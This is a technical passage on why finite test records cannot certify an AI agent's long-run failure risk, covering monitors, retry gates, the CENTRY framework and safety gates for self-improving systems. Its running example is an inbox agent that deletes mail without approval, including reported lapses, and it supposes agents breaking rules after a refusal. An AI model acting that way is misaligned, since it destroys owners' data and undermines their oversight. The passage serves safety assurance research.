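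A finite record can miss a system's behaviour in unmeasured conditions as well as in the future. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026) considers a machine that has to carry out a planned sequence of movements, where the designers have an imperfect model of it and a finite set of measurements. If the plan passes through conditions in which nobody has measured the machine, two possible model errors can fit all the data and still take the machine to different places. A certifier that must never approve an unsafe plan then has to abstain or give a uselessly wide bound, unless it assumes limits on the model error. For long-run risk, the corresponding assumption has to exclude the bad continuations, as Wu and colleagues do by computing a set of states that the machine cannot leave.

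### A failure settles the question, but a clean record does not

A finite record can still provide strong evidence against an infinite-horizon bound. F(∞) is never smaller than F(T), so evidence that F(T) is above 1% is also evidence that F(∞) is. If 15 of 500 independent deployments fail by day 100, that is strong evidence against the vendor's 1% claim, because a true F(100) of 1% would produce 15 or more failures in only about 2 of every 10,000 such trials. No result from the same trial could support the claim as strongly. Even if none of the 500 deployments fails, the auditor can put a tight upper bound on F(100) but only the trivial bound of 100% on F(∞).

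A single agent's record is just as one-sided, since it can settle the question "will it ever fail?" only as yes.

In computer science, a finite record can show that a safety property was violated but generally cannot show that it will always hold. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, informally describe a safety property as stipulating that some "bad thing" does not happen while a program runs. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, formally defines a property as a set of infinite runs, and a safety property as one for which every violating run has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can repair. "The agent never deletes mail without approval" is a safety property because an unapproved deletion remains a violation even if someone later restores the message. No finite stretch of obedience guarantees that the agent will keep obeying the rule, because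 its next action could always be an unapproved deletion. Liveness properties instead require that something good eventually happens, for example that the agent eventually answers every request. A long delay cannot refute such a property, since the answer may still come.

Reading a program instead of watching it solves the problem only in some cases, according to Pérez-Acle (2026) in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. He imagines a gatekeeper who must decide whether programs written by an AI assistant may run, and who can read the code and run it for as long as needed. For a rule of the form "never do X", the gatekeeper can eventually catch every violating program by running it until it does X. Pérez-Acle proves that no procedure can eventually clear every safe program without also clearing an unsafe one. His argument uses programs that work on a puzzle and do X only if they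 solve it. Such a program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a procedure that cleared all the safe programs and no unsafe ones would also detect every computation that never ends, which Turing's work on the halting problem rules out.

One of his examples searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and does X if it finds one. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians had not settled when he wrote. It passed every test of up to a million steps.

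This result concerns the worst case. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstacle is typical of programs built to cause it, not of programs in general. Someone who can read the code can permanently rule out the risk for many particular programs, such as one that contains no command for deleting mail, but an observer who has only a record of past episodes cannot do this even for a simple program.

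### Logs with unresolved episodes

The range of possible values for F(∞) has a simple structure. Let p be the chance that an agent that has survived the window ever fails afterwards. Then

$$F(\infty) = F(T) + S(T)\,p.$$

The window determines F(T) and S(T) but contains no information about p, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, arrive at the same formula for a practical question with a finite horizon. An organisation has logs of an AI agent and wants to know how much harm the agent would do after a change to its safety checks. In some logged episodes, the change would have made no difference or the harm had already happened, so the log settles the outcome. In others, the agent would have gone on in a way that the log does not contain. If $q_0$ is the share of episodes that the log shows to be harmful, m the share it leaves unresolved, and p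 the unknown rate of harm among the unresolved ones, the risk after the change is

$$q = q_0 + m\,p.$$

The probability distribution of the log does not depend on $p$. A longer log therefore gives better estimates of $q_0$ and $m$, but it does not determine where the risk lies between $q_0$ and $q_0 + m$.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with an agent working in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. They logged 7,200 episodes without any checks and then considered two "retry gates", which refuse actions that a monitoring program rates as risky and let the agent try something else. The log contains no refusals, so nobody can tell from it how the agent would react to one. It might give up every time or break the rules at the next opportunity. Using the log alone, they bounded the rate of harm between 24.4% and 34.5% for the first gate and between 10.0% and 45.1% for the second. The limit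 for approval was 25%, which lies inside both intervals. The second interval is wider because that gate would have refused an action in 41% of the episodes, compared with 14% for the first.

The researchers needed new observations to settle the unresolved part. They restored the sandbox to its state just before each refusal and let the agent continue, which gave harm rates of 27.9% for the first gate and 15.8% for the second. Live runs with the gates in place gave 28.8% and 16.5%. Both sets of runs led to the same decisions, to reject the first gate and approve the second.

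Reruns help only if they resemble what would have happened. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the possible error of the reruns, multiplied by m, is at least as large as the distance between the true risk and the limit, no procedure can approve the safe change more often than it is allowed to approve an unsafe one. For the second gate, the distance was about 9 percentage points and m was about 35%, so reruns that might misstate the harm rate by 26 points or more would have been no better than rolling the auditor's die.

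For the infinite-horizon risk F(∞), the unresolved share of deployments is S(T), the share that have not failed by the end of the window, so a better record leaves more of them unresolved. An agent with a 9.5% window risk leaves 90.5% unresolved, and if an agent never fails in the window, all of its deployments are unresolved and F(∞) can be anything from 0 to 100%. Nobody can rerun the time after the window to fill the gap, because it has no end.

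### Proper scores and the tails of distributions

A separate result, easily mistaken for the argument above, concerns forecasters who report a whole probability distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, study numerical properties of distributions that they call max-functionals. When two distributions are mixed in any proportions, the max-functional of the mixture is the larger of their two values. The largest possible loss is an example. If one kind of failure destroys at most 100 messages and another up to 10,000, any mixture of the two has a maximum of 10,000, even if the second kind makes up only a millionth of it.

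Write s(A, B) for the expected score of forecast A when the truth is B, with lower scores better. Let G be the true distribution, H one with a larger maximum, and M = λH + (1 − λ)G a mixture containing a small share λ of H. The expected score is an average over outcomes, so s(M, M) = λ s(M, H) + (1 − λ) s(M, G). For a proper score, the true distribution is always at least as good a forecast as any other, which gives s(M, M) ≤ s(G, M) and s(M, H) ≥ s(H, H). Putting these together,

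$$0 \le s(M,G) - s(G,G) \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\big[s(G,H) - s(H,H)\big].$$

As λ shrinks, the right-hand side goes to zero, while the maximum of M stays equal to the maximum of H. A forecast can therefore be wrong about the maximum by any amount and still have a score arbitrarily close to perfect. This holds for every proper score with finite expected values, including scores that give extra weight to large losses.

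The inequality concerns a forecaster who assigns probability to large losses that cannot occur. Leaving out large losses that can occur matters more for safety, and the same steps show that it worsens the expected score just as little. Suppose a failure destroys between 1 and 100 messages, with each number equally likely, except that one failure in 10,000 destroys a mailbox of 10,000 messages. The continuous ranked probability score, a common score for whole distributions, here adds up the Brier scores of the forecasts "at most x messages" for every x. A forecast that leaves out the loss of the mailbox has an expected score about 0.0001 worse than the true distribution's, which is about 17.7.

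Asking the forecaster for only the maximum would not help. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that no scoring function makes the true value of a max-functional the unique best report, unless that value is the same for all the distributions considered. Some other quantities that can't be scored alone, such as the variance, can be scored if the forecaster reports one more number with them. But for most max-functionals of practical interest, no finite list of well-behaved extra numbers is enough.

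Brehmer and Strokorb's setting differs from the problem of the finite window in two respects. Their tester sees every outcome in full, and a strictly proper score favours the true distribution over the other by a small amount that enough data will reveal. In the mailbox example, 30,000 failures would include at least one wipe-out with a probability of about 95%. Brehmer and Strokorb rule out a general guarantee that a score close enough to the best possible one implies a correct tail. For the five continuations in the table, the outcomes that matter are missing, and the difference in score is exactly zero.

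The infinite-horizon risk F(∞) is not a max-functional, because an equal mixture of agents with F(∞) = 10% and agents with F(∞) = 90% has F(∞) = 50%, not 90%. If we could observe whether each agent ever fails, we could score forecasts of F(∞) with the ordinary Brier score. But no one can observe that an agent never fails, and a better scoring rule would not change that. This obstacle differs from Brehmer and Strokorb's, which longer observation cannot remove.

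### Is this only the problem of induction?

Past observations never logically guarantee anything about the future, but people still rely on them when they cross bridges. If the argument about continuations were only an instance of this problem, it would count equally against every engineering test, and a vendor could reasonably ignore it.

Part of the problem is common to all testing, which assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones. 299 clean deployments support the claim F(100) ≤ 1% for the next deployment only if it resembles those tested. A new version of the language model or an owner with an unusual mailbox could make it different.

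Suppose the assumption holds and all deployments, past and future, are alike. The auditor can then learn F(100) as precisely as the budget allows, but F(∞) remains undetermined because every row of the table is compatible with this assumption. To say anything about F(∞), the auditor must also assume something about later days within a deployment.

Any constant daily hazard above zero makes eventual failure certain. A vendor who wants F(∞) to be at most 1% therefore cannot rely on the most natural assumption, that later days will be like earlier ones, unless the hazard has been exactly zero all along. Otherwise the vendor has to argue that the hazard will fall fast enough for its sum over all days to be finite. If a single agent runs for 1,000 days without failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence that a constant hazard is no more than about 0.3% per day. But no number of clean days can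 show that the hazard is zero, which makes F(∞) 0, rather than one in a billion, which makes it 100%.

Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, call a hypothesis verifiable if, for any error rate the tester chooses, there is a method that stays within that rate and, given enough data, accepts the hypothesis if it is true. They prove, under mild conditions, that a hypothesis is verifiable exactly when it is "open", meaning that if it is true of one probability distribution, it is also true of all distributions close enough to that one. Two distributions are close if they give nearly the same probabilities to events that a finite observation can settle. The hypothesis that a coin is exactly fair is not open, because a biased coin can be arbitrarily close to a fair one. Data can refute exact fairness but never verify it. The hypothesis that the probability of heads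 is between 0.49 and 0.51 is open, so enough tosses will verify it if it is true.

On this test, "F(100) is below 1%" is open. If the true value is 0.5%, small changes to the agent leave it below 1%, and a large enough trial will confirm this. Engineers rely on margins like this, but "F(∞) is below 1%" is not open, however large the margin. Suppose one agent has F(∞) = 0 and another behaves identically for n episodes and then fails. We can make the two as close as we like by choosing a large enough n, but the second still has F(∞) = 100%. "F(∞) is above 1%" is open, because if it is true, F(T) already exceeds 1% at some finite T, and enough deployments of that length will reveal it.

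Genin and Kelly also describe a weaker kind of success. An observer who believes that an agent will never fail, and gives up the belief at the first failure, will end up with the right answer whether or not the agent ever fails. But this policy puts no limit on the chance that the belief is wrong on any particular day, and the vendor would need such a limit to attach "95% confidence" to the 1% bound.

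## How per-episode errors add up over a long horizon

Even when the hazard is constant and future episodes are like past ones, forecasts of it have to be extremely accurate, because small errors accumulate over the window. An inbox agent with a hazard of 0.001 per episode gets through 1,000 episodes with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368, so its window risk F(1000) is about 63%. A monitor that forecasts 0.0005 for every episode puts F(1000) at about 39%, yet its expected Brier score is only 0.00000025 worse than that of a forecast of 0.001.

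When hazards are small, the survival probability is close to e raised to minus the sum of the hazards. If every hazard forecast is too low by ε, the true probability of surviving T episodes is about e^(−εT) times the forecast. An error of 0.0001 per episode makes the true survival probability about 10% lower than forecast over 1,000 episodes and 63% lower over 10,000.

Errors in opposite directions largely cancel. If a monitor forecasts 0.0015 on even days and 0.0005 on odd days, it is wrong every day, but its estimate of F(1000) is almost exactly right. The danger over a long horizon is consistently understating the risk, even slightly.

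### The rule of three

Suppose an agent completes n independent episodes without a failure, each with the same hazard p. The probability of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = -2.996 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The last step uses ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting operations on more than 30 patients without a complication.

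After 10,000 clean episodes, the limit is 0.0003 per episode. At that hazard, the chance of another 10,000 clean episodes is again 5%, so the risk over the next 10,000 could be as high as 95%. The same holds for any n, because a clean record always leaves room for a 95% risk over a further stretch of equal length. Shorter horizons do better:

| Further episodes | Upper limit on window risk after 10,000 clean episodes |
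|---|---|
| 33 | 1% |
| 171 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 95% |

To support a limit of 1%, a tester needs about 300 times as many clean episodes as the horizon contains.

The 95% is a worst case, and a reader who takes it as a prediction will overestimate the risk. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose estimating the failure rate as 2/(5n) after n trials without a failure. For the inbox agent, this is 0.00004 per episode, or a 33% risk over the next 10,000 episodes. They also warn that combining several worst-case limits compounds the pessimism. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes the same confusion in drug safety, where regulatory guidance applies the rule to side effects that first appear after a drug's launch, which can make them look more common than they are.

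Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend averaging over all possible rates, weighted by their plausibility, instead of using an upper limit in further calculations. The result depends on the weights chosen before seeing the data. If every hazard between 0 and 1 starts out equally plausible, the risk over the next 10,000 episodes is about 50%. With the Jeffreys prior, another common choice that gives more weight to hazards near 0 and 1, it is about 29%. Both figures are far above the vendor's 1%.

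### A finite-horizon theorem and its tolerance

Banerjee and Raju's monitoring framework, CENTRY, includes a theorem that turns step-by-step forecasts into a guarantee for a whole window. The framework divides an AI system's risk among its data, hardware and model components. Each component has a budget, the largest risk that its operators will accept. At a given moment, the monitor forecasts the probability $\hat p_k^{(j)}$ that component j will be over budget k steps later, for each k from 1 to T.

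The theorem has three assumptions. First, the true probability is never more than $\hat p_k^{(j)} + \varepsilon_{\text{cal}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{cal}}$ is the calibration error. This bound is one-sided, so a monitor that overstates the risk satisfies it. Second, the monitor intervenes, for example by switching to a safer model or requiring human approval, to keep every forecast at or below $\delta_k^{(j)} - \varepsilon_{\text{cal}}$, where $\delta_k^{(j)}$ is an allowance. Third, the allowances for all components and steps add up to at most δ. Under these assumptions, all three components stay within budget throughout the T steps with probability at least 1 − δ.

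The first two assumptions keep each true probability within its allowance. The union bound (Boole's inequality) then completes the proof, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Control engineers divide a total failure allowance in the same way. For example, *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) replaces one joint limit with separate limits that are easier to compute with.

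If all 3T allowances are equal, each is δ/(3T), so the calibration error can be at most

$$\varepsilon_{\text{cal}} \le \frac{\delta}{3T}.$$

With δ = 0.01 and T = 1,000, the tolerance is about 0.0000033. An error of this size uses up the whole allowance, so the monitor would have to keep every forecast at zero. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 900,000 trials without a violation to show that the true probability is no higher than the tolerance when the forecast is zero. The Brier score would be almost no help, since an error of this size changes its expected value by about one part in a hundred billion.

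Even 900,000 clean trials would not fully establish the assumption, because the theorem needs the error limit to hold after every possible history, while trials measure the average error over the histories that happen to occur. Banerjee and Raju also treat the component risks as hidden quantities that the monitor infers, so a tester would first need an independent way to tell whether a component was over budget. They have not yet tested the framework experimentally and state that each deployment would need its own evidence for the assumptions.

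The tolerance shrinks as the horizon grows. At a million steps it is 3.3 in a billion, which takes 900 million error-free trials to check. A fixed error ε above zero supports the guarantee only up to T = δ/(3ε), so no such error is small enough for every T. For example, a monitor with an error of 0.0001, excellent by ordinary standards, supports it for only 33 steps.

Banerjee and Raju have separate results for endless operation, but these do not bound the chance of ever going over budget. One result is that if regulation shrinks any excess over the budgets by a constant fraction per step on average, apart from a bounded disturbance, then the average excess eventually stays below a fixed level. Another is that the excess tends to zero if the disturbances are summable. Banerjee and Raju point out that violations may still never stop, because a component could keep going over budget by smaller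 and smaller amounts. Both results also concern the monitor's own risk ratings, so they apply to true risk only if the ratings track it.

### Risk budgets for endless operation

An agent that is meant to run forever needs allowances that shrink. One common choice gives episode k the allowance

$$\delta_k = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

These allowances add up to exactly δ because the sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6. The union bound also holds for infinitely many events, so if each episode's failure probability stays within its allowance, F(∞) is at most δ.

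The calibration error has to fit inside the allowance too. For the vendor's 1%, the allowances and the clean trials needed to check a forecast of zero are:

| Episode k | Allowance | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0061 | 490 |
| 10 | 0.000061 | 49,000 |
| 100 | 0.00000061 | 4.9 million |
| 1,000 | 0.0000000061 | 490 million |

An agent's own record cannot show that its per-episode hazards have a finite sum. At episode k it has at most k − 1 clean episodes, so the rule of three can only put its hazard below roughly 3/k. The sum of 3/k over all k is infinite, so failure would be certain if the hazard equaled this limit at every episode. Spreading the allowed risk more slowly does not help, because any steadily decreasing sequence of allowances with a finite sum eventually stays below 3/k. Trials on many copies of the agent can cover more episodes, but only up to some finite k.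 Beyond that, the vendor needs a mechanism whose error rate follows from its design.

### Gates for systems that change themselves

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies a system that keeps proposing changes to its own parameters and a gate that accepts or rejects each one. Let $\delta_n$ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step n, and $\text{TPR}_n$ (the true positive rate) the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens requires

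$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \delta_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \text{TPR}_n = \infty.$$

The first condition leaves a positive chance of never accepting an unsafe change. The second excludes gates that are safe only because they eventually reject everything.

A classifier gate measures some features of a proposed change and accepts it if they look safe enough. If safe and unsafe changes overlap in these features, a stricter threshold rejects more of both. Scrivens proves that $\text{TPR}_n$, the probability of accepting a safe change, is at most a constant times $\delta_n^\beta$, where $\delta_n$ is the risk and β is below 1. When the risk follows a schedule such as 1/n², the probabilities of accepting safe changes also have a finite sum, and the system eventually stops improving.

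The practical cost is clearer over a finite number of steps N with a total risk budget B. The best classifier spreads the budget evenly, and the expected number of useful changes it accepts, if every proposal is safe, is

$$U^*(N,B) = N\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(B/N) + \Delta\big).$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Δ is the distance in standard deviations between the bell curves for safe and unsafe changes. With a million steps, B = 1 and Δ = 1, the gate may accept an unsafe change with probability one in a million. This puts its threshold 4.75 standard deviations from the centre of the unsafe curve and 3.75 from the centre of the safe curve, so the gate accepts only about 87 in a million safe changes. Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 for a verifier, a gate that accepts a change only if it can prove the change safe.

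The figure of 87 depends heavily on the budget B and the separation. B = 1 is a loose budget. If all million proposals were unsafe, the gate would accept at least one with probability 63%, which is also the probability that an agent with a hazard of 0.001 fails within 1,000 episodes. With B = 0.01, the formula gives about 2 useful changes. With B = 1 and a separation of three standard deviations, it gives about 40,000. Scrivens reports separations of 0.06 to 0.09 in three physical systems, which would put the ceiling below 2. The verifier's 500,000 comes from accepting half of all safe changes and is not a ceiling.

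As an exception to the impossibility result, a classifier can in principle meet both conditions if the allowances shrink only just fast enough to be summable, as 1/(n ln² n) does. The ceiling on useful changes still applies for every finite N, and it rises slowly, from 55 at 100,000 steps to 87 at a million.

Scrivens starts with a controller known to be safe in a fixed list of scenarios, where it keeps at least a distance m from every obstacle. If a change of size x in the parameters can shift the machine's path by at most L times x, the verifier accepts any change smaller than m/L, because the path cannot reach an obstacle. The verifier's risk is zero only if L is large enough and the machine encounters only the listed scenarios. All accepted versions also lie close to the original, so larger improvements need a new verified starting point.

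Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with 147,456 adjustable parameters. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. L was estimated from random probes and multiplied by five as a safety margin. All 50 changes tested inside the permitted region were safe, but that result alone only implies that the rate of unsafe changes is below about 6%. The claim that the rate is zero depends on L. For models with up to 17,408 adjustable parameters, Scrivens derives L mathematically instead of estimating it.

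### Statistical tests in place of proofs

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test on fresh data. At attempt k, the probability of accepting a change that is not an improvement must be at most $\alpha_k$, whatever happened earlier, and the $\alpha_k$ must add up to at most δ. By the union bound, the probability of ever accepting such a change is then at most δ. "Improvement" refers to a chosen performance measure, so the theorem does not cover rare catastrophes.

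This design avoids CENTRY's calibration problem because the tester sets the error rate. If the data are independent random draws, the binomial distribution determines how strong a result must be for an error rate of one in a billion, without anyone running a billion trials. The drawback is that the test often misses real improvements. Wu, Yin and colleagues computed the chance of accepting a modest real improvement from at most 512 observations, with $\alpha_k = 0.05/[k(k+1)]$. The chance was 23.6% at the first attempt, 4.6% at the tenth and 1.0% at the fortieth. Even with the best possible test, it would fall from 62% to 4%.

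They also prove a limit on the total number of acceptances. Suppose that no test result is more than C times as likely under a real improvement as under no improvement, with the same C at every attempt. The gate then accepts a real improvement at attempt k with probability at most $C\alpha_k$, so the expected number of acceptances over all time is at most Cδ, and the system almost surely stops changing. A slow schedule does not avoid this, because the chance of accepting a good change falls at least in proportion to the allowance, whereas in Scrivens's bound it falls more slowly. However, with 512 observations that are each +1 or −1, C can be as large as 2⁵¹², so the result is too loose to show when the changes stop.

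A tester can avoid the limit by collecting more data at later attempts. Wu, Yin and colleagues give a sample size that is sufficient for a simple test. For an average gain of 0.1 on the same scale, a total error budget of 5% and a 90% chance of acceptance, this size is about 3,700 observations at attempt 10, 6,300 at attempt 1,000 and 9,900 at attempt one million. Endless operation is therefore feasible in this setting if fresh data remain available and later improvements are as large as early ones.

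### Dependent failures and the union bound

Wu, Yin and colleagues add that controlling the lifetime error does not require summable levels. This is consistent with the summability test for hazards, because hazards are conditional on no earlier failure and error levels are not. Suppose 1% of inbox agents have a fault that makes them fail in every episode, and the others never fail. The probability of failure is 1% in every episode, so these probabilities have an infinite sum, but F(∞) is 1%. The hazard is 1% in the first episode and zero afterwards.

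Engineers who object that union bounds are too pessimistic usually have dependence between episodes in mind. When episodes are independent, the bound is close to the exact value at the levels that matter for safety. For 1,000 independent episodes with a failure probability of 0.00001 each, the sum is 1% and the exact product formula gives 0.995%. At 0.0001 the figures are 10% and 9.5%, and only at 0.001 do they differ widely, at 100% and 63%. *FPR* (2018), which describes a fast way to estimate a robot's risk of hitting obstacles, uses the sum because it is accurate at low failure probabilities. In the CENTRY example, replacing the union bound with the exact product would raise the tolerance only from 0.00000333 to 0.00000335.

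Strong dependence between episodes can change the probability of at least one error. *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (Salako, 2025) derives the tightest possible bounds when only the separate probabilities are known. For 1,000 events with a probability of 0.001 each, the probability of at least one can be anywhere from 0.1%, if they always happen together, to 100%, if no two ever happen together.

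*Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Janson, Schmerling and Pavone, 2015) gives the example of a planner that checks a robot's collision risk at a series of points along its path. As the points get closer together, the sum of the risks grows without limit and the product formula for independent events approaches 100%, although the true risk has not changed. A robot that is too far to the left at one point is almost certainly too far to the left a millimetre later, and both methods count this as a new danger. *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) uses the joint distribution of the whole path to obtain much tighter upper bounds, and lower bounds that show how pessimistic the upper bounds still are.

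The objection also applies to CENTRY. Its forecasts cover each future step separately, and its component risks change slowly by assumption, so a component over budget at one step will probably still be over budget at the next. If violations typically last 100 steps, adding up the per-step probabilities overstates the chance of at least one violation about a hundredfold.

Forecasting hazards removes this pessimism, because the formula for F(T) is exact under any dependence. The forecasts still need to be just as accurate. If a tester knows only that each hazard forecast may be too low by ε, the sum of the hazards may be too low by εT. Dependence between episodes gives no reason to expect a smaller error, since a monitor that overlooks some risk is likely to make the same mistake every day.

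A tester can also treat the whole window as a single trial. Just as 299 clean deployments supported a 1% limit on F(100), 299 clean deployments of 1,000 steps each would support a 1% limit on F(1,000), however strongly the steps depend on one another. This takes 299,000 steps, about a third of the 900,000 trials above. Janson and colleagues similarly simulate a robot's whole path many times and count collisions. They reduce the number of runs by making collisions artificially common and then correcting for this with weights. That requires a mathematical model of the robot's random disturbances, and nobody has a comparable model of how an AI agent will handle future email.

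## Assumptions under which finite evidence supports a long-run bound

To claim that F(∞) is at most 1%, a vendor has to add an assumption that excludes the bad continuations of a clean record. The vendor could argue that the system may have no fault, that it moves among a limited set of states in a partly known way, that harm further in the future counts for less, or that one theory on a list correctly describes the system. Only the first two lead to a bound on F(∞), while the other two lead to bounds on other quantities that are easy to mistake for it.

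### A chance of having no fault

Suppose the hazard has the same value q in every episode, but nobody knows q. Since any constant hazard above zero makes eventual failure certain, averaging the survival probability over an assessor's beliefs about q gives

$$S(\infty) = \lim_{T\to\infty} E\big[(1-q)^T\big] = P(q=0).$$

The chance of never failing is therefore the probability that the hazard is exactly zero. The uniform and Jeffreys priors, which gave risks of about 50% and 29% over the next 10,000 episodes, assign zero probability to that value, so under both, F(∞) is 100% after any clean record.

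Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) argue in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that it is reasonable to believe some software has a failure probability of exactly zero. Software fails because of design mistakes, and a simple, carefully checked program may contain none that matter for safety, in which case its failure probability is zero over any length of operation. If the program is fault-free with probability P, its reliability over any future period is at least P. For a system that must handle 10,000 independent demands in its lifetime, an assessor who wants 90% confidence of no accident can show either that the probability of an accident per demand is at most about one in 100,000 or that the program is fault-free with probability 90%.

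To combine P with a clean record, the assessor also needs beliefs about q in case there is a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that experts can supply these, because people judge probabilities well mainly where they get quick feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Instead, they look for the worst case. They prove that among all priors with probability P at zero, the one that gives the lowest predicted reliability puts the remaining 1 − P on a single hazard $q_N$. After $t_{\text{past}}$ episodes without a failure, the probability of surviving $t_{\text{fut}}$ more is

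$$R = \frac{P + (1-P)(1-q_N)^{t_{\text{past}}+t_{\text{fut}}}}{P + (1-P)(1-q_N)^{t_{\text{past}}}}.$$

If $q_N$ is close to 1, a few clean episodes are almost proof that there is no fault. If it is close to 0, the fault hardly matters over a limited future. The worst value is in between, where a fault could easily have caused no failures so far but still cause one later. When the future is as long as the past, the minimum probability of a future without failures is 2√P/(1 + √P), which is 83% for P = 0.5 and 97% for P = 0.9. Strigini and Povyakalo read "above 80%" and "more than 95%" from their graph and apply these figures to a safety system in a fleet of cars that has run for a year and is to run for another.

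The table gives the worst-case reliability for other horizons.

| Future length, as a multiple of the clean record | P = 0.5 | P = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 82.8% | 97.4% |
| 10 | 59.6% | 92.7% |
| 100 | 51.6% | 90.5% |
| No end | 50% | 90% |

A clean record greatly raises the guaranteed reliability over a short future. As the future lengthens, the worst-case hazard shrinks towards zero and the guaranteed reliability falls back to P, so the clean record adds nothing to the guarantee for F(∞). A vendor who wants a worst-case F(∞) of 1% must be 99% sure before the first episode that the program is fault-free.

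A less careful choice of prior hides this. Suppose P = 0.5 and the assessor treats every hazard between 0 and 1 as equally plausible if there is a fault. Although this prior looks pessimistic, with an average hazard of 50% for a faulty program, it makes small hazards very unlikely. After 1,000 clean episodes, the predicted reliability over the next 1,000 is therefore 99.95%, compared with 83% in the worst case.

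A single failure shows that the product is not fault-free, and P drops to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo think this is right, since engineers who find a design fault in a product they believed was fault-free take it out of service and repair it, which creates a new product with a new prior. A clean record cannot confirm that a product is fault-free, so the evidence for P has to come from other sources. These might include earlier products from the same process, or the share of faults that the company's proofs and inspections usually catch.

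Nobody can be certain that those earlier products were fault-free either. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest replacing the exact zero with a hazard very close to it. This adds little risk over a finite lifetime, since a hazard of one in a billion per episode adds only 0.001% over 10,000 episodes. But the bound on F(∞) is lost, because it requires a hazard of exactly zero.

The episodes must also be independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that if an assessor doubts this, their worst-case confidence in a bound can rise as clean tests accumulate, then peak and fall towards zero. A very long clean run can suggest that the tests are near-copies of one another, in which case thousands of successes are about as much evidence as one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022)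 finds that confidence cannot fall this way if the assessor initially gives some probability to the system having no faults. Its example is a nuclear reactor's protection system that an assessor is 70% confident has no faults.

Strigini and Povyakalo have simple products in mind, and an inbox agent built on a language model is not one. The lapses that Shen and colleagues observed also rule out a claim that the agent is fault-free. A better candidate for that claim would be a short program between the agent and the mailbox that blocks every deletion lacking a recorded approval. The vendor's 1% would then mean 99% confidence that this program is correct and that the agent has no other way to delete mail.

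### Systems with a known structure

A clean record adds little to the long-run guarantee because a fault could be arbitrarily rare. It would add much more if the vendor could rule out very rare faults. With P = 0.5 and a hazard of at least 0.001 whenever there is a fault, 10,000 clean episodes raise the probability of fault-freeness to at least 99.995%. Strigini and Povyakalo discuss this idea, which goes back to the 1990s, and object that nobody can usually demonstrate such a minimum hazard. It may be possible to do so for a system whose workings are partly known.

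The standard model is a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. Statistical model checking simulates many runs of such a system and uses them to draw statistical conclusions about a property. "Fails within 1,000 steps" is easy to check because every run can stop after 1,000 steps. For "ever fails", a run can stop if it fails, but it is unclear when to stop one that has not failed. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, reported that no technique existed for checking unbounded properties, such as "ever fails", of systems that testers can observe only from outside.

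The simplest remedy is to cap the length of each run and treat the property as false if the run has not settled it. Arora and Rao (2019), in *The Bouquet Algorithm for Model Checking Unbounded Until*, note that this can reduce accuracy. For the property "ever fails", every run that has not failed by the cap counts as safe. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) adds that an estimate from fixed-length runs carries no statistical confidence about such a property, even if the estimate happens to be accurate.

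*Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) gives a rule for when to stop a run that requires only a lower bound $p_{\min}$ on the system's nonzero transition probabilities. In a finite Markov chain, every run eventually enters a set of states that it cannot leave and keeps returning to all of them. If none of these states is a failure, a run that reaches them without failing will never fail.

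The observer does not have a map of the chain, but can watch for signs of such a set. Suppose that a run has been moving back and forth between two states for a long time. If there is a way out, it starts from one of these states, and the run takes it with probability at least $p_{\min}$ on each visit to that state. If the run has left each state k times and always stayed within the pair, the probability of missing an existing exit is at most

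$$(1-p_{\min})^k.$$

With $p_{\min}$ = 0.01, about 500 visits to each state give more than 99% confidence that there is no exit, regardless of the size of the rest of the chain.

A run may seem to settle in one set of states, then leave it and seem to settle in another. Each of these candidate sets adds a chance of error, and their number isn't known in advance. Daca and colleagues therefore allow an error of δ/2 for the first candidate, δ/4 for the second and so on, so that the total is at most δ however many there are. With δ = 0.001 and $p_{\min}$ = 0.01, the run must visit each state of the first candidate about 757 times, and the required number of visits per state rises by about 69 with each later candidate.

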